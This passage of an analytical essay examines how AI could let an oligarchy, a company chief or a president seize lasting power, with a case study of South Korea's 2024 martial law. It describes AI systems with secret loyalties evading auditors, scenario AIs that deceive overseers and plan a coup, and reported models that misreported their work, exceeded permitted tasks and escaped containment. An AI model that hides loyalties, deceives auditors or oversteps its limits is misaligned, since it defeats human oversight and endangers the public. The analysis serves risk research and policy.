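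Enforcing a pact before the technology is ready could require large sacrifices. In the scenario with rival companies, the AI systems estimate that making enough new chips will take almost a year. Governments therefore shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for the first few months, because inspectors can easily check that machines are off.

Members would also have to trust the design of the AI that enforces their agreement. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AI systems make a secret bargain and build a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it, while the public treaty serves as a decoy. The American AI tells the White House about the bargain, but the Chinese AI hides it from China's leaders, who lose power around 2030 in a coup that the two systems planned. A member of a ruling group who secretly influenced the enforcer's design could cheat the others in the same way.

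A pact would need rules for replacing members who died or left, or the group would eventually shrink to one member even if everyone kept the agreement. If the pact also gave the group uncontested military and economic dominance, it could last far longer than the Venetian oligarchy did. Finnveden and colleagues argue that loyal AI could let a dominant institution survive for millions of years. Such a pact would protect the members from one another, but people outside the group would have no power over them.

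### The premises behind each outcome

The argument that one person would end up in control needs five premises:

1. Nobody outside the group can protect a member whom the others attack.
2. AI can do the allies' work, so one person could govern alone.
3. At least one member wants to rule alone, or fears that another member will.
4. That member can gain control of the AI before the others are able to stop it.
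5. The group has not already set up a pact that AI can enforce.

The argument for a durable oligarchy needs four:

1. The group can defend itself against everyone outside it.
2. Enough members can stop any one of them from taking over, either with AI of their own or through a veto that the shared AI respects.
3. They notice an attempt while they can still defeat it.
4. This balance survives deaths, new AI models and unequal growth, or lasts until AI can enforce a pact.

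Automation supports both arguments, because one person would no longer need allies and a group would no longer need soldiers and officials. The disagreement is mainly about whether a member could get control of the AI before the others could respond. The Oversight Committee's arrangement therefore looks fragile, because all its members depend on one project's AI and someone who corrupted its training could override every veto at once. If several members had separate AI systems of similar strength, one act of sabotage would be less likely to give one person control, although a war between the members would be more destructive.

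The premise that someone wants to rule alone is easier to satisfy, because it requires only one member of the group. If each of fifteen members independently had a 10 per cent chance of being willing to try, there would be a 79 per cent chance that at least one was. But a larger group also has more people who could notice and resist an attempt, so adding members does not necessarily make sole rule more likely.

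An oligarchy might last without an AI-enforced pact if its members took turns in power. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Trebbi and colleagues, 2015) models elites who share power through elections even though nothing binds them to do so and citizens pose no threat of rebellion. This supports the idea that powerful people can have their own reasons to respect an election. But the loser has less reason to accept defeat if the winner can retrain the AI while in office and prevent another election. Taking turns would therefore still require that no officeholder could change the AI alone.

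How long the group went without a binding pact would matter too. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. Sole rule and an enforced pact might both be such states. As an invented example, if the yearly chance of sole rule were 2 per cent and no pact were possible, the chance of one person taking over within thirty years would be about 45 per cent. If the group also had a 6 per cent chance each year of setting up a pact, sole rule would come first only about a quarter of the time. A group could therefore risk takeover by one member every year and still be more likely to end as an oligarchy.

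Kokotajlo and colleagues describe another possible outcome, in which the committee gives up its power. Some members may prefer to share power widely, and they could warn Congress if others plotted against democracy. Congress could do little against a united committee that controlled all the AI, but if the committee were split, the AI would not serve only one faction, and Congress might be able to take control of it. Congress would still need to be able to act, which is a reason to preserve outside checks even after they become too weak to restrain the group by themselves.

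## Deliberate seizure by a small group with AI

The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* gets control of AI by a president's order and only later becomes hard to restrain. A small group might instead use AI to get past checks that still work. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a detailed case for this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They use "coup" broadly, to include self-coups and takeovers by the head of a company. Their argument needs five premises:

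1. AI will become better than the best human experts at the skills that seizing power requires.
2. It will be able to replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs.
3. A few people will control it.
4. Some of them will want to use it to take power.
5. Others will fail to notice or stop them.

These premises are connected. Someone whose AI is far better than everyone else's, for example, would also find it easier to hide a plot.

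### The skills that seizing power requires

Forethought is most concerned about AI's skills in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and breaking into computer systems. If each copy of an AI that surpassed experts in these fields needed about as much computation as a human brain, one project might run between 1 billion and 10 billion copies by 2030. A full-time employee works about 1,750 hours a year and a copy could work all 8,760, so the copies would do as much work as 5 to 50 billion people.

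That estimate depends on AI becoming as efficient as the brain. An AI army would also need robots to build and operate its weapons. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But robots still need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

AI may also gain different skills at different times. In AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson said studies of AI persuasion had surprised him. In one, as he remembered it, AI comments on a Reddit forum ranked close to the top 1 per cent for persuasiveness. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, expected the study would never be published because the researchers had broken the forum's rules, so it is weak evidence. Davidson thought strategic planning would come later than coding or mathematics, where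 a computer can check the answers. A political plan may take years to succeed or fail, and many other things affect the result. A plotter might therefore have expert help with hacking well before getting reliable political advice. However, if AI takes over AI research, progress could speed up so much that all these skills appear at around the same time.

### Why plotters try to look certain of victory

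In *Seizing Power*, Singh examined 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana told him that they had joined whichever side they thought would win, and that their politics had little to do with their choice. Singh therefore rejected the common explanation that a coup works like an election, in which officers back the side they agree with. He also rejected the idea that a coup is like a battle won by the more competent side, because soldiers of the same country are reluctant to fight one another. Orbach (2017) describes both explanations in a review, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*.

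A coup is a coordination game, in which an officer's choice depends on whether he expects the coup to succeed. Suppose that being on the winning side is worth 10 to him and being on the losing side is worth nothing. He also prefers the government, so supporting it is worth an extra 2 whatever happens. If the coup has a chance *p* of success, joining is worth 10*p* and resisting is worth 10(1 − *p*) + 2. He will join if he puts *p* above 60 per cent, even though he would rather the coup failed.

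Officers' beliefs about one another can matter more than the number of troops on each side. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev commanded more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that officers were deserting the plot. The plotters stopped trusting their troops to obey and called off an attack on the parliament.

Orbach accepts Singh's general idea but doubts some of his conclusions. Seven of the eight cases that Singh studied in depth come from Ghana, and his data begin only in 1950. In July 1944, the German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. Their colleagues stopped believing this once they learned that Hitler was alive, because both sides assumed that soldiers who admired him would not follow anyone else. In Turkey in 2016, rebels occupied a major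 television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Plotters have to convince others that they will succeed, and what people believe depends on their loyalties and on whether they can hear from the other side.

### When the soldiers are machines

A machine that obeys one commander would carry out his order even if every other unit seemed likely to resist. Human soldiers would still be influenced by who they expected to win, but a few machines might be enough to change their expectations. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need only a tenth of the military's AI systems if the other nine-tenths did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The active tenth could occupy the capital, and the lack of resistance would make it look as though the plotter had won.

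If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could also influence their expectations directly by telling all of them at once that the coup had already succeeded. An AI workforce might also let the plotters stay in power despite widespread dissatisfaction. Davidson recalls that a military government in Ghana handed over power because so many people were dissatisfied with it.

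But automation could also make coups harder. Human soldiers may join a coup they dislike because they expect their comrades to join. A machine that always refused unlawful orders would not join for that reason, so an army of them might resist a coup that human soldiers would have accepted. The outcome would then depend on what developers and officials decided years earlier about how the machines should respond to unlawful orders and who should check that they comply. Part of the contest that Singh describes would therefore take place during training and procurement.

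The main historical objection to the argument is that military coups almost never succeed in mature democracies. Forethought attributes this to soldiers, who support democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. If that is right, the record is reassuring only as long as armies consist mostly of people. Przeworski's explanation is that people in rich countries have too much to lose. If he is right, more of the protection would remain even if AI replaced soldiers, because a rich plotter would still risk a comfortable life. We cannot tell from history which explanation is better, because every army so far has depended on human soldiers.

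### AI that openly serves its leaders

Leaders can make AI loyal to themselves without any conspiracy. Forethought imagines a company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some employees want the system to refuse unethical requests, but managers persuade the company that this would reduce productivity, so it trains the system to follow any legal instruction. The managers may be thinking only of productivity, but the system will now help with harmful acts that are still legal, which might include building a hidden loyalty into the company's next model. Similarly, a head of state could argue that military AI should obey him because he commands the armed forces.

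Training AI to follow the law instead raises the question of who interprets the law. If the AI followed the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, it might serve intentions that nobody else knew about. If it deferred to a court or a committee, that body could take power itself. Soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that awarded itself the powers of the president and the legislature, but an AI trained to defer to the court might enforce the ruling. If the AI relied on its own reading of the text, someone might find a loophole that its developers had missed. Forethought does not claim to have solved this problem. It recommends testing the rules against a very large number of unlikely cases and requiring several officials to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons.

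### AI with a secret loyalty

If an AI system's loyalty is secret, opponents don't get the chance to object that they would have if it were open. Forethought thinks the person most likely to benefit from a secret loyalty is an executive at a leading AI company. The executive could have the company's AI systems do the technical work, so no engineer would need to know. A loyal model could then pass the loyalty on to models it helps build, including some that an army later adopts.

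Researchers have already produced AI models with simple secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download, where auditors who could question a model but not examine its internal workings failed to detect the loyalties. These loyalties were narrow, affecting the model's behaviour only in particular circumstances. Researchers don't yet know whether current methods could produce a model that continually looks for ways to help its beneficiary.

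*A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes a related problem in a commercial product. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. The case shows that a model can defer to one person without its maker having disclosed it, though it is not evidence of a plot.

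*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets out three conditions for a secret loyalty to be catastrophic. The plotter must be able to produce the intended loyalty without causing other strange behaviour, the AI must hide it from the developer and other overseers, and the AI must be capable enough and in the right position to act on it. According to the post, the first condition is already met, or nearly so, and the danger will probably begin once AI can do AI research by itself, because the loyalty could then persist from one model to the next.

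The post also argues that a secret loyalty should be easier to guard against than harmful goals that an AI develops by accident. A secret loyalty benefits particular people, so auditors can test whether the AI favours them. There may be about 25 obvious candidates, and between 500 and 2,000 more counting insiders with access to the training systems. The plotter also has to tell the AI what he wants, so a record of people's instructions could expose him. If investigators catch him, they can keep him away from the next model.

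Different companies' systems could also check one another, since one person is unlikely to have corrupted them all. But according to the post, one company will probably pull too far ahead for its rivals' AI to check its work. Logging instructions helps only if the head of the company cannot turn the logging off. A plotter still risks being exposed years later because, as Davidson told AXRP, someone could discover a new test and use it on a stored copy of the old model.

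### Exclusive access and the chance that rivals catch up

A plotter's opponents could use AI to resist him if theirs were as good as his, but Forethought expects access to the best AI to narrow. Rising costs may leave only a few companies able to build the most advanced models, and a government might merge their projects for security. Inside a project, AI may replace the researchers who now need the newest models for their work. Executives could also demand unrestricted access for themselves while denying it to employees.

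Rivals may catch up before anyone can exploit a lead in AI. Forethought notes, however, that the leader could buy more computer chips, lobby for rules that hold competitors back or sabotage their work. Once AI speeds up research, a lead of a few months could also become a large difference in ability. How long a lead must last depends on the plan. Breaking into computer systems might take days, whereas an army needs years to adopt new weapons unless a crisis speeds this up. A short lead is therefore more dangerous if the army has already automated.

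Two companies restricted their strongest cyber capabilities in 2026. In the spring, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software weaknesses at scale, was too dangerous for public release. It gave access to its own staff and a few customers, then to partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix weaknesses in important systems. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk on the company's own scale. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would have access to its full cyber capabilities. The companies' descriptions do not establish that the two models are comparable, but if they are, OpenAI caught up with Anthropic within about half a year.

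These restrictions could make seizing power harder, because defenders get time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tools. Forethought recommended in 2025 that developers share cyber capabilities first with the people who protect critical systems. But the restrictions also make access exclusive. Anthropic, a private company, chose which partners could use the model to protect themselves through Project Glasswing, and no public body had agreed on criteria for that choice.

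Which effect is larger depends on who can use the unrestricted models and who monitors that use. Forethought thinks a dangerous capability is most likely to lead to a coup when only one actor has it. It wants developers to share such capabilities with auditors, government institutes and representatives of both the legislature and the executive, and to let several parties monitor their use. Giving access to a group of large companies is a step in that direction, but it would not stop a coup by an executive who could use the full model without leaving a record that outsiders can read.

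### A company chief who takes over quietly

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* tells a story in which all five premises are true. It assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend, that other people cannot reliably check what goals an AI has, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its CEO wants power.

In July 2027 the chief executive of OpenBrain expects the government to take control of his company or regulate it out of existence. He wants AI to cure diseases and bring prosperity, and he also likes being in charge. AI already does most of the company's research, and he has private access to a version that never refuses a request. In August he has it make the company's next model secretly loyal to him. A few submissive employees help relax the company's oversight without knowing why. He has not decided how to use the model's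 loyalty, but he thinks he may lose the chance to secure it if he waits.

Later that year the President sets up an Oversight Committee, and the chief loses his special access. The committee seems to control the AI, but the AI already works for him. When other members think of taking more power, it exaggerates the risks and talks them out of it. In 2028 the government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals. The rivals' chiefs suspect him and have their own AI systems audit his, but his AI is so much more capable that it deceives them.

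The AI then spreads through the economy and the government. It designs software for autonomous weapons and hides flaws in it that would let the chief take control. It also promotes him on social media, and a politician close to him wins the presidency. He replaces the President's advisers with his own supporters until he makes the real decisions. The President and Congress keep their titles, and he never needs to stage a coup.

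The story describes a deliberate seizure, though not a sudden overthrow. The seizure also depends on people having weakened several checks for other reasons. OpenBrain replaced human researchers to work faster and neglected security because it might slow progress, and the government removed the company's competitors to stay ahead of China. The chief's plan might have failed at a company where many people still had to approve each change.

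### Whether the AI would obey

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that two of the story's assumptions are in tension. If nobody can reliably tell what goals an AI has, its developers cannot easily know that they gave it the right ones. From the outside, a chief who uses a loyal AI to take power looks the same as one whom an AI is using until it no longer needs him. The chief would have to be extremely confident that the AI was not fooling him.

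In the AXRP interview, Filan argued that an AI that can hide a loyalty from auditors might also hide its own aims from the plotter. Even a 5 per cent chance of this might put off an executive who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company could train its AI to pass outsiders' tests while keeping its own best tests secret from the AI. He also expected companies to deploy AI widely despite some risk that it had the wrong goals, so planning a coup might add little to the danger they already accepted. But he conceded that a plotter would have to deploy the AI faster than a cautious company would, and that fear of losing control could stop the plotter.

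If the AI deceived the plotter, the coup could still go ahead. Forethought points out that such a coup might succeed for a time, until the AI took power for itself. The AI's disobedience therefore protects the constitution only if the plotter discovers it beforehand or the AI fails him during the attempt.

Recent evidence suggests that leading models do not always stay within their instructions. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without asking for further instructions.

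Other OpenAI systems had already crossed such limits outside the company. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that two models had escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and that another had accessed an Australian health database. An agent also got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company then paused training and other work that let its most capable models use outside tools.

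A plotter would have reason to worry about an agent like this. If it went further than he had authorised, it might expose him, and if it misreported its work, he could not tell whether his preparations were complete. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at completing tasks and worse at staying within limits. These models were too persistent, which is different from refusing to help their users or being unwilling to break the law. Such persistence also weakens the hope that military AI would reliably refuse an unlawful order, since a model that ignores one kind of limit may ignore another. And because OpenAI noticed the problem and intends to correct it, a patient plotter could wait for a more obedient model.

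### Who would want to seize power

Davidson thinks it likely that somebody would try to seize power, because many people want more power and AI will put a few of them in a position to get it. This does not show that any particular executive or official would try. But OpenAI's founders took the possibility seriously. The AI Futures Project quotes an email, made public in a lawsuit, in which Ilya Sutskever warned against a structure that would let one person become a dictator if he chose to.

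Some people may have no ambition to rule until an opportunity appears. The chief in the story acts out of fear of the government and decides only afterwards how to use what he has gained. Forethought suspects that many potential plotters are opportunists of this kind, which is partly why it expects modest safeguards to help. For example, a rule requiring several people to approve changes to a model could deter an executive who would misuse the model only if it were easy, though a determined executive might find a way to remove the rule. Such a rule would also be easier to agree on while nobody knows who will have the best chance of taking power, because even powerful people then have reason to fear that it will be somebody else.

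### Whether governments would step in

Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to stage a coup. A manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons, and soldiers are loyal to the law. Governments also buy from several suppliers, who would all have to join the plot. AI could remove both obstacles if machines replaced the soldiers and one company's AI designed most of the weapons.

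Even then, an army would be hard to subvert. Davidson expects it to use hundreds of specialised AI systems on different equipment, rather than thousands of copies of one robot soldier. A company would have to be able to control enough of these systems, even though military contractors would review the designs and armed forces already look for foreign spies. He thinks this might be impossible. A company that dominated industry could instead build its own force, since factories that make general-purpose robots might also be able to make weapons. That would avoid the army's inspections, but it would only work if the government overlooked the danger from a very large business.

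Governments might also step in too late, or in a way that helps the plotter. In the OpenBrain scenario, the company's chief has already corrupted the AI by the time the Oversight Committee meets, and the government then eliminates his competitors. Forethought warns that merging AI development into a single project would leave nobody outside it with the knowledge to audit it. A merger might reduce other dangers, such as a reckless race between companies or theft by foreign spies, so the risk of a coup is not a decisive argument against it.

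The AI Futures Project believes that a government that took the danger seriously could prevent the head of an AI company from making AI loyal to himself, and that this would be easier than preventing AI from developing harmful goals by accident. The government would need to know early what the companies were doing, and to have oversight of every employee, including the company's head, before AI could conceal its goals. If AI proved so hard to control that the government had to slow its development, officials would probably be watching the companies closely anyway, which would make a secret takeover less likely.

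Forethought also recommends that governments use AI from several independent projects to develop military systems, so that a plot inside one company would leave much of the military unaffected. This protection depends on the projects having similarly capable AI. If one project were far ahead, its AI might break into systems the others had built, and the military would be under pressure to buy only from that project.

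## Seizure from inside the highest office

A president already commands an army, while the head of an AI company would first have to gain control of one. Some people who study AI risk therefore think that the American president and the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party have the easiest routes to permanent power. On this view, neither would need a secret drone army or superhuman powers of persuasion, because soldiers, police and intelligence officers already take orders from whoever holds the office.

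Almost every state gives one person effective control of its armed forces, and gives that person more discretion in an emergency. Rapid progress in AI would probably count as an emergency. The government would want to keep dangerous systems away from foreign enemies and reckless companies, and most officials would support the president in this. In emergencies, officials tend to carry out orders of doubtful legality. Courts often defer to the president on national security, and by the time a judge rules against an action, it may be irreversible.

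As in other coups, the leader does not need most people's help, as long as they do not resist. Suppose a president orders troops to take over an AI company's computing centres. A general who doubts that the order is lawful would risk his career by refusing, and his replacement would probably carry it out. If every step is as ambiguous as this one, resistance is as hard to organise as it is against backsliding.

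Others who want power may also prefer to work through the president. An AI company, or an AI system with aims of its own, might find it easier to influence one person than to build a rival force. Foreign conquerors have usually worked through local rulers too. After 1945 the American occupiers of Japan governed through the emperor and the existing bureaucracy, whereas in 2003 the American-led occupiers of Iraq dismantled the state, which led to chaos.

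In China, fewer institutions constrain the leader. He would mainly need to replace enough of his subordinates with AI systems, which he might want to do anyway because they would carry out policy more reliably. Controlling one country would not give a ruler control of the world, however. If the United States and China stayed about equally strong, the result might be a standoff between two rulers.

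### Where drift becomes a plan

A president could take many of the early steps without meaning to stay in power. He might put military AI under his direct command to protect it from foreign spies, and classify the details for the same reason. Later, once AI had given him overwhelming force, he would have to decide whether to give it up. If he kept it, this would be a breakdown followed by a seizure under the definitions used here, but nobody could have identified the seizure while the checks were failing.

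One way to look for a plan to seize power is to ask whether a step would make sense for a leader who expected to leave office on schedule. Such a leader would have reason to guard a computing centre, but not to send troops to stop parliament from voting. This test will miss some plans, because a careful plotter would choose steps that also have an innocent purpose.

### Whether stable democracies are safe

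Adolf Hitler, Vladimir Putin, Viktor Orbán and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan all weakened their countries' elections from lawful office, without sending the army against the government. The absence of military coups in stable democracies therefore may not show that they are safe from seizure. Svolik's finding that age does not protect democracies against takeovers by incumbents supports this argument. But none of the four countries was an old democracy when its leader took office, and Hitler had stormtroopers even though he did not need the army.

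Another reply is that the reassuring record contains little independent evidence, because rich democracies have shared the same technology, alliances and political ideas. Wealth and stability have also not always prevented coups. Argentina was among the richest countries in the world before its long series of coups, and Chile was a stable democracy until its coup in 1973.

By a rough calculation, if 1,000 independent years of democratic government had passed without a coup, the yearly risk could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, because at that rate there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no coups. If those years were so closely related that they provided only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, the risk could be as high as 3 per cent a year, or 26 per cent over a decade. The record therefore rules out less than it seems to, although it does not show that the risk is near those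 limits.

The last reply is that rapid AI progress would change what leaders want and fear. A president who expects to face voters in two years, or to be at his successor's mercy in four, has reasons for restraint. Those reasons lose their force if he expects AI to have settled who holds power by then. He may also fear that a successor would mishandle the technology or use new powers against him. People would find it harder to agree on which actions were unacceptable, because the situation would have no precedent.

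This reply is the most important for AI and has the least evidence behind it. Democracies have survived existential threats with their institutions intact, though usually when they faced a clear foreign enemy and expected normal politics to return. The argument also assumes that checks are slow, which is true of elections and court cases, but a legislature can sometimes act within hours.

### How often self-coups succeed

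John Chin and Joe Wright, two of the political scientists behind the Colpus dataset of coups, present its figures in an article republished by Asia Times. They count a case as a self-coup only if the leader takes a concrete, observable and illegal step to stay in office longer or gain more power. They exclude Bolivia in 2017 because the courts approved the end of presidential term limits.

Chin and Wright record 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the past decade. More than four out of five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. Over half targeted the courts or the legislature, and about 40 per cent targeted an election or its winner. Only a quarter involved an emergency declaration. Chin and Wright include Donald Trump's pressure on officials to overturn the 2020 election, but they think a long history of democracy makes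 self-coups unlikely in countries such as the United States.

In a University of Essex thesis, Zhu uses a different count, which covers leaders who tried to stay in office beyond their constitutional limits, including those who first changed the law. Of 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023, 64 (77 per cent) succeeded. Thirty took place in democracies, all but one of them presidential. Every attempt to remove term limits or to cancel or delay an election succeeded, but only one of the four leaders who refused to accept defeat stayed in office. Zhu concludes that success depends less on whether the step is legal than on how far the leader already controls the courts, legislature and security forces.

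It is not always clear which events count as self-coups. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) combined eight datasets with new research and found 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, in countries of all kinds, as well as 90 candidates that did not fully meet the criteria.

The high success rate does not mean that a typical president could succeed. Suppose 100 leaders consider a self-coup and 60 of them would fail. If 50 of those 60 realise this and do nothing, 40 of the remaining 50 will succeed. The success rate will be 80 per cent, although only 40 of the original 100 could have succeeded. Obedient AI might increase both attempts and successes, because leaders who now hold back would no longer have to worry about whether their officers would obey.

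### Seoul, 3 and 4 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea had spent much of his term deadlocked with an opposition-controlled National Assembly. He declared martial law without the support of his own party's leaders, which Chin and Wright call very unusual.

- **Before the announcement,** Yoon summoned enough ministers for the Cabinet meeting that the law requires. Han Young-hye's *Yoon cleared again in perjury appeal tied to Han insurrection trial* reports that an appeals court later thought he was trying to meet the minimum conditions for martial law.
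- **At about 10:30 pm** he declared martial law on television. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control. Police closed the gates of the Assembly, and some members climbed the fence.
- **Shortly before midnight** special forces landed there by helicopter. An officer at the command that controls the airspace over Seoul later testified that he had held up their clearance because nobody had explained the flight, which delayed them by about forty minutes.
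- **At about 12:30 am** soldiers broke windows and entered the building, where parliamentary staff blocked their way. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon told him by phone to break down the doors and drag people out. He did not do it, and Yoon denies ordering him to remove members. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the capital's defence command testified that he too had received an order to bring members out, and that he told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly.
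- **Just after 1 am** all 190 members present voted to end martial law, including 18 of the 108 from Yoon's party.
- **At about 4:30 am** Yoon announced that he would lift it.

The vote needed a majority of all 300 members, or 151. Yoon's opponents would have won without the 18 members of his party who joined them, but those 18 showed hesitant soldiers that he had lost support on his own side. He could have prevented the result by keeping 40 more members out of the chamber. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* argues that the attempt looked clumsy at first, but that later details showed how narrowly democracy had survived.

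Soldiers' choices still mattered after the vote, because the Assembly could demand an end to martial law but could not cancel it. OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025) attributes the failure of martial law partly to the military's reluctance to use force. The political scientist Kang Won-taek traces some of that reluctance to May 1980, when the army killed many protesters in Gwangju.

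The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December. His bodyguards blocked investigators who came to arrest him on 3 January 2025, but most of the guards stood aside at the second attempt twelve days later. In April the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office. KBS World's *‘Grave Breach of Constitutional Order’* reports the court's finding that there had been no genuine national emergency.

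In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judge found that he had tried to seize the Assembly, arrest his opponents and hold unchecked power indefinitely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). If that finding stands, the case was a deliberate seizure. Yoon says he meant only to warn the opposition about its abuse of legislative power. An appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

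Two other cases against Yoon have gone further. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in the first of the martial-law cases to reach it, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court cut his sentence for sending drones over Pyongyang in about October 2024 from 30 years to 23. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that prosecutors said he wanted to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. If they are right, the plan began at least two months before he announced martial law.

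### If the soldiers had been machines

Some of the obstacles that stopped Yoon depended on people inside the chain of command, and obedient AI would have removed them.

| Obstacle | Effect in 2024 | If AI obeyed the president |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who controlled the airspace | Held up the special forces | None: the system clears the flight at once |
| Commanders and soldiers at the Assembly | Did not drag members out | None |
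| Parliamentary staff and crowds | Slowed soldiers who were unwilling to hurt them | Weaker, unless the president is unwilling to hurt them |
| The Assembly's vote | Showed that the attempt was failing | Members might not reach the chamber, and machines could ignore the result |
| Impeachment and the Constitutional Court | Removed him from office | A ruling that nobody could enforce |

The forty-minute delay alone might have decided the outcome. Without it, the soldiers could have been inside the building before midnight, when many members were still on their way. This is a guess, since the soldiers might have hesitated just as much an hour earlier, though machines would not have.

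South Korea's human officials were not a reliable check either. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, told military counterintelligence to arrest 14 politicians, including the Assembly's speaker. The justice minister, Park Sung-jae, ordered the official in charge of exit bans to come to work and had the prison service find out how much room it had. An appeals court found that Park knew the declaration was unconstitutional, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years* (2026). The men closest to Yoon mostly complied, while much of the resistance came from officers who were expected to carry out the orders they received that night.

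Law-following AI might have done better than Park, depending on which laws it checked. A system that checked only for a Cabinet meeting and a formal declaration might have accepted Yoon's order, since he had tried to satisfy those requirements. A system that also applied the rule against a president stopping the Assembly from meeting should have refused to close the gates. Designers would need to make the AI check an order's effects as well as its paperwork.

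### A president who could direct every official

A president can also gain power over the civil service without using the military. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, argues that American presidents have been limited less by the Constitution than by the difficulty of supervising nearly 3 million employees. Officials can delay, misread an instruction or not know what the president wants. He thinks AI could remove this limit, and that today's technology is enough or nearly enough to do so.

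AI could first monitor officials' emails and memos for signs of dissent. The White House could then train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts to predict what the president would want. Agencies would have to submit each draft decision to the model. A president now has time for perhaps twenty or thirty major issues, but the model could also predict the president's view on a wetlands permit or a rule about organic labels. Staff would occasionally check a sample of its answers with the president and correct the model.

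This would put into practice the *unitary executive theory*, which holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president personally. The Supreme Court has increasingly accepted the theory, partly because the whole nation elects the president. Rozenshtein thinks AI shows the consequences of that reasoning, and suggests that the friction of an independent-minded bureaucracy may protect the country from tyranny.

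Rozenshtein describes four other ways AI could enlarge presidential power. Constant AI-enabled attacks could make emergency powers permanent, and more than 40 national emergencies are already in force. Automated enforcement could catch every visa overstay or tax error, even though Congress wrote harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore minor cases. Government messages could drown out other voices. Secret military AI could act before Congress or the courts knew about it.

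The last of these may give the president less personal control. In Rozenshtein's own example, an American AI system detects an intrusion at 3:47 am and disables foreign military networks within minutes, and the president hears about it at breakfast. The executive branch has become more powerful, but whoever wrote the system's rules made the decision. The model of the president's preferences has a similar weakness. The president has no view for it to predict on thousands of obscure questions, so the staff who train and correct it would effectively decide them. Power could therefore pass to a few aides without the president noticing.

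In a reply, DiNapoli (2026) considers how a model centred on the Oval Office could change decision-making, official records and the limits on presidential power. The records could also serve as a check, because a model that reviewed every decision would leave a more complete trail than conversations between officials, but only if someone outside the White House could read it.

### Whether the other branches could keep up

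Congress, the courts and the states could use AI too. A congressional committee that now needs months to examine a programme could have AI read every contract and order within a day. Judges could use it to find contradictions in the government's evidence, and state governments could use it to find unlawful federal actions and challenge them immediately. This would weaken the argument that presidents will always act before anyone can respond.

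Rozenshtein recommends several measures that would help. Congress could require the executive to get its approval before using highly capable AI, and could make emergencies lapse after 30 or 60 days unless it renews them. It could also bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised it on technical questions. An inspector general with access to secret systems could examine government AI. But a president can veto such laws, interpret them narrowly or classify the relevant facts.

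Even with better analysis, the other branches would be weaker than the executive, because a court would still need the executive branch to enforce its judgments, and AI that obeyed only the president could ignore those judgments. The other branches therefore need their own AI and some say over whom the executive's AI obeys. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to replace federal workers under this administration or a later one, so there may be limited time to settle whom that AI obeys.

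### What governments did with AI in 2025 and 2026

Rozenshtein cites an early example of AI applied to the American civil service. In January 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation, and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies. Meta had released the model for anyone to download, so the company could not have refused DOGE access. DOGE later asked employees to describe what they had achieved each week and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein infers that the same methods could detect disloyalty, but does not report that DOGE used them for this.

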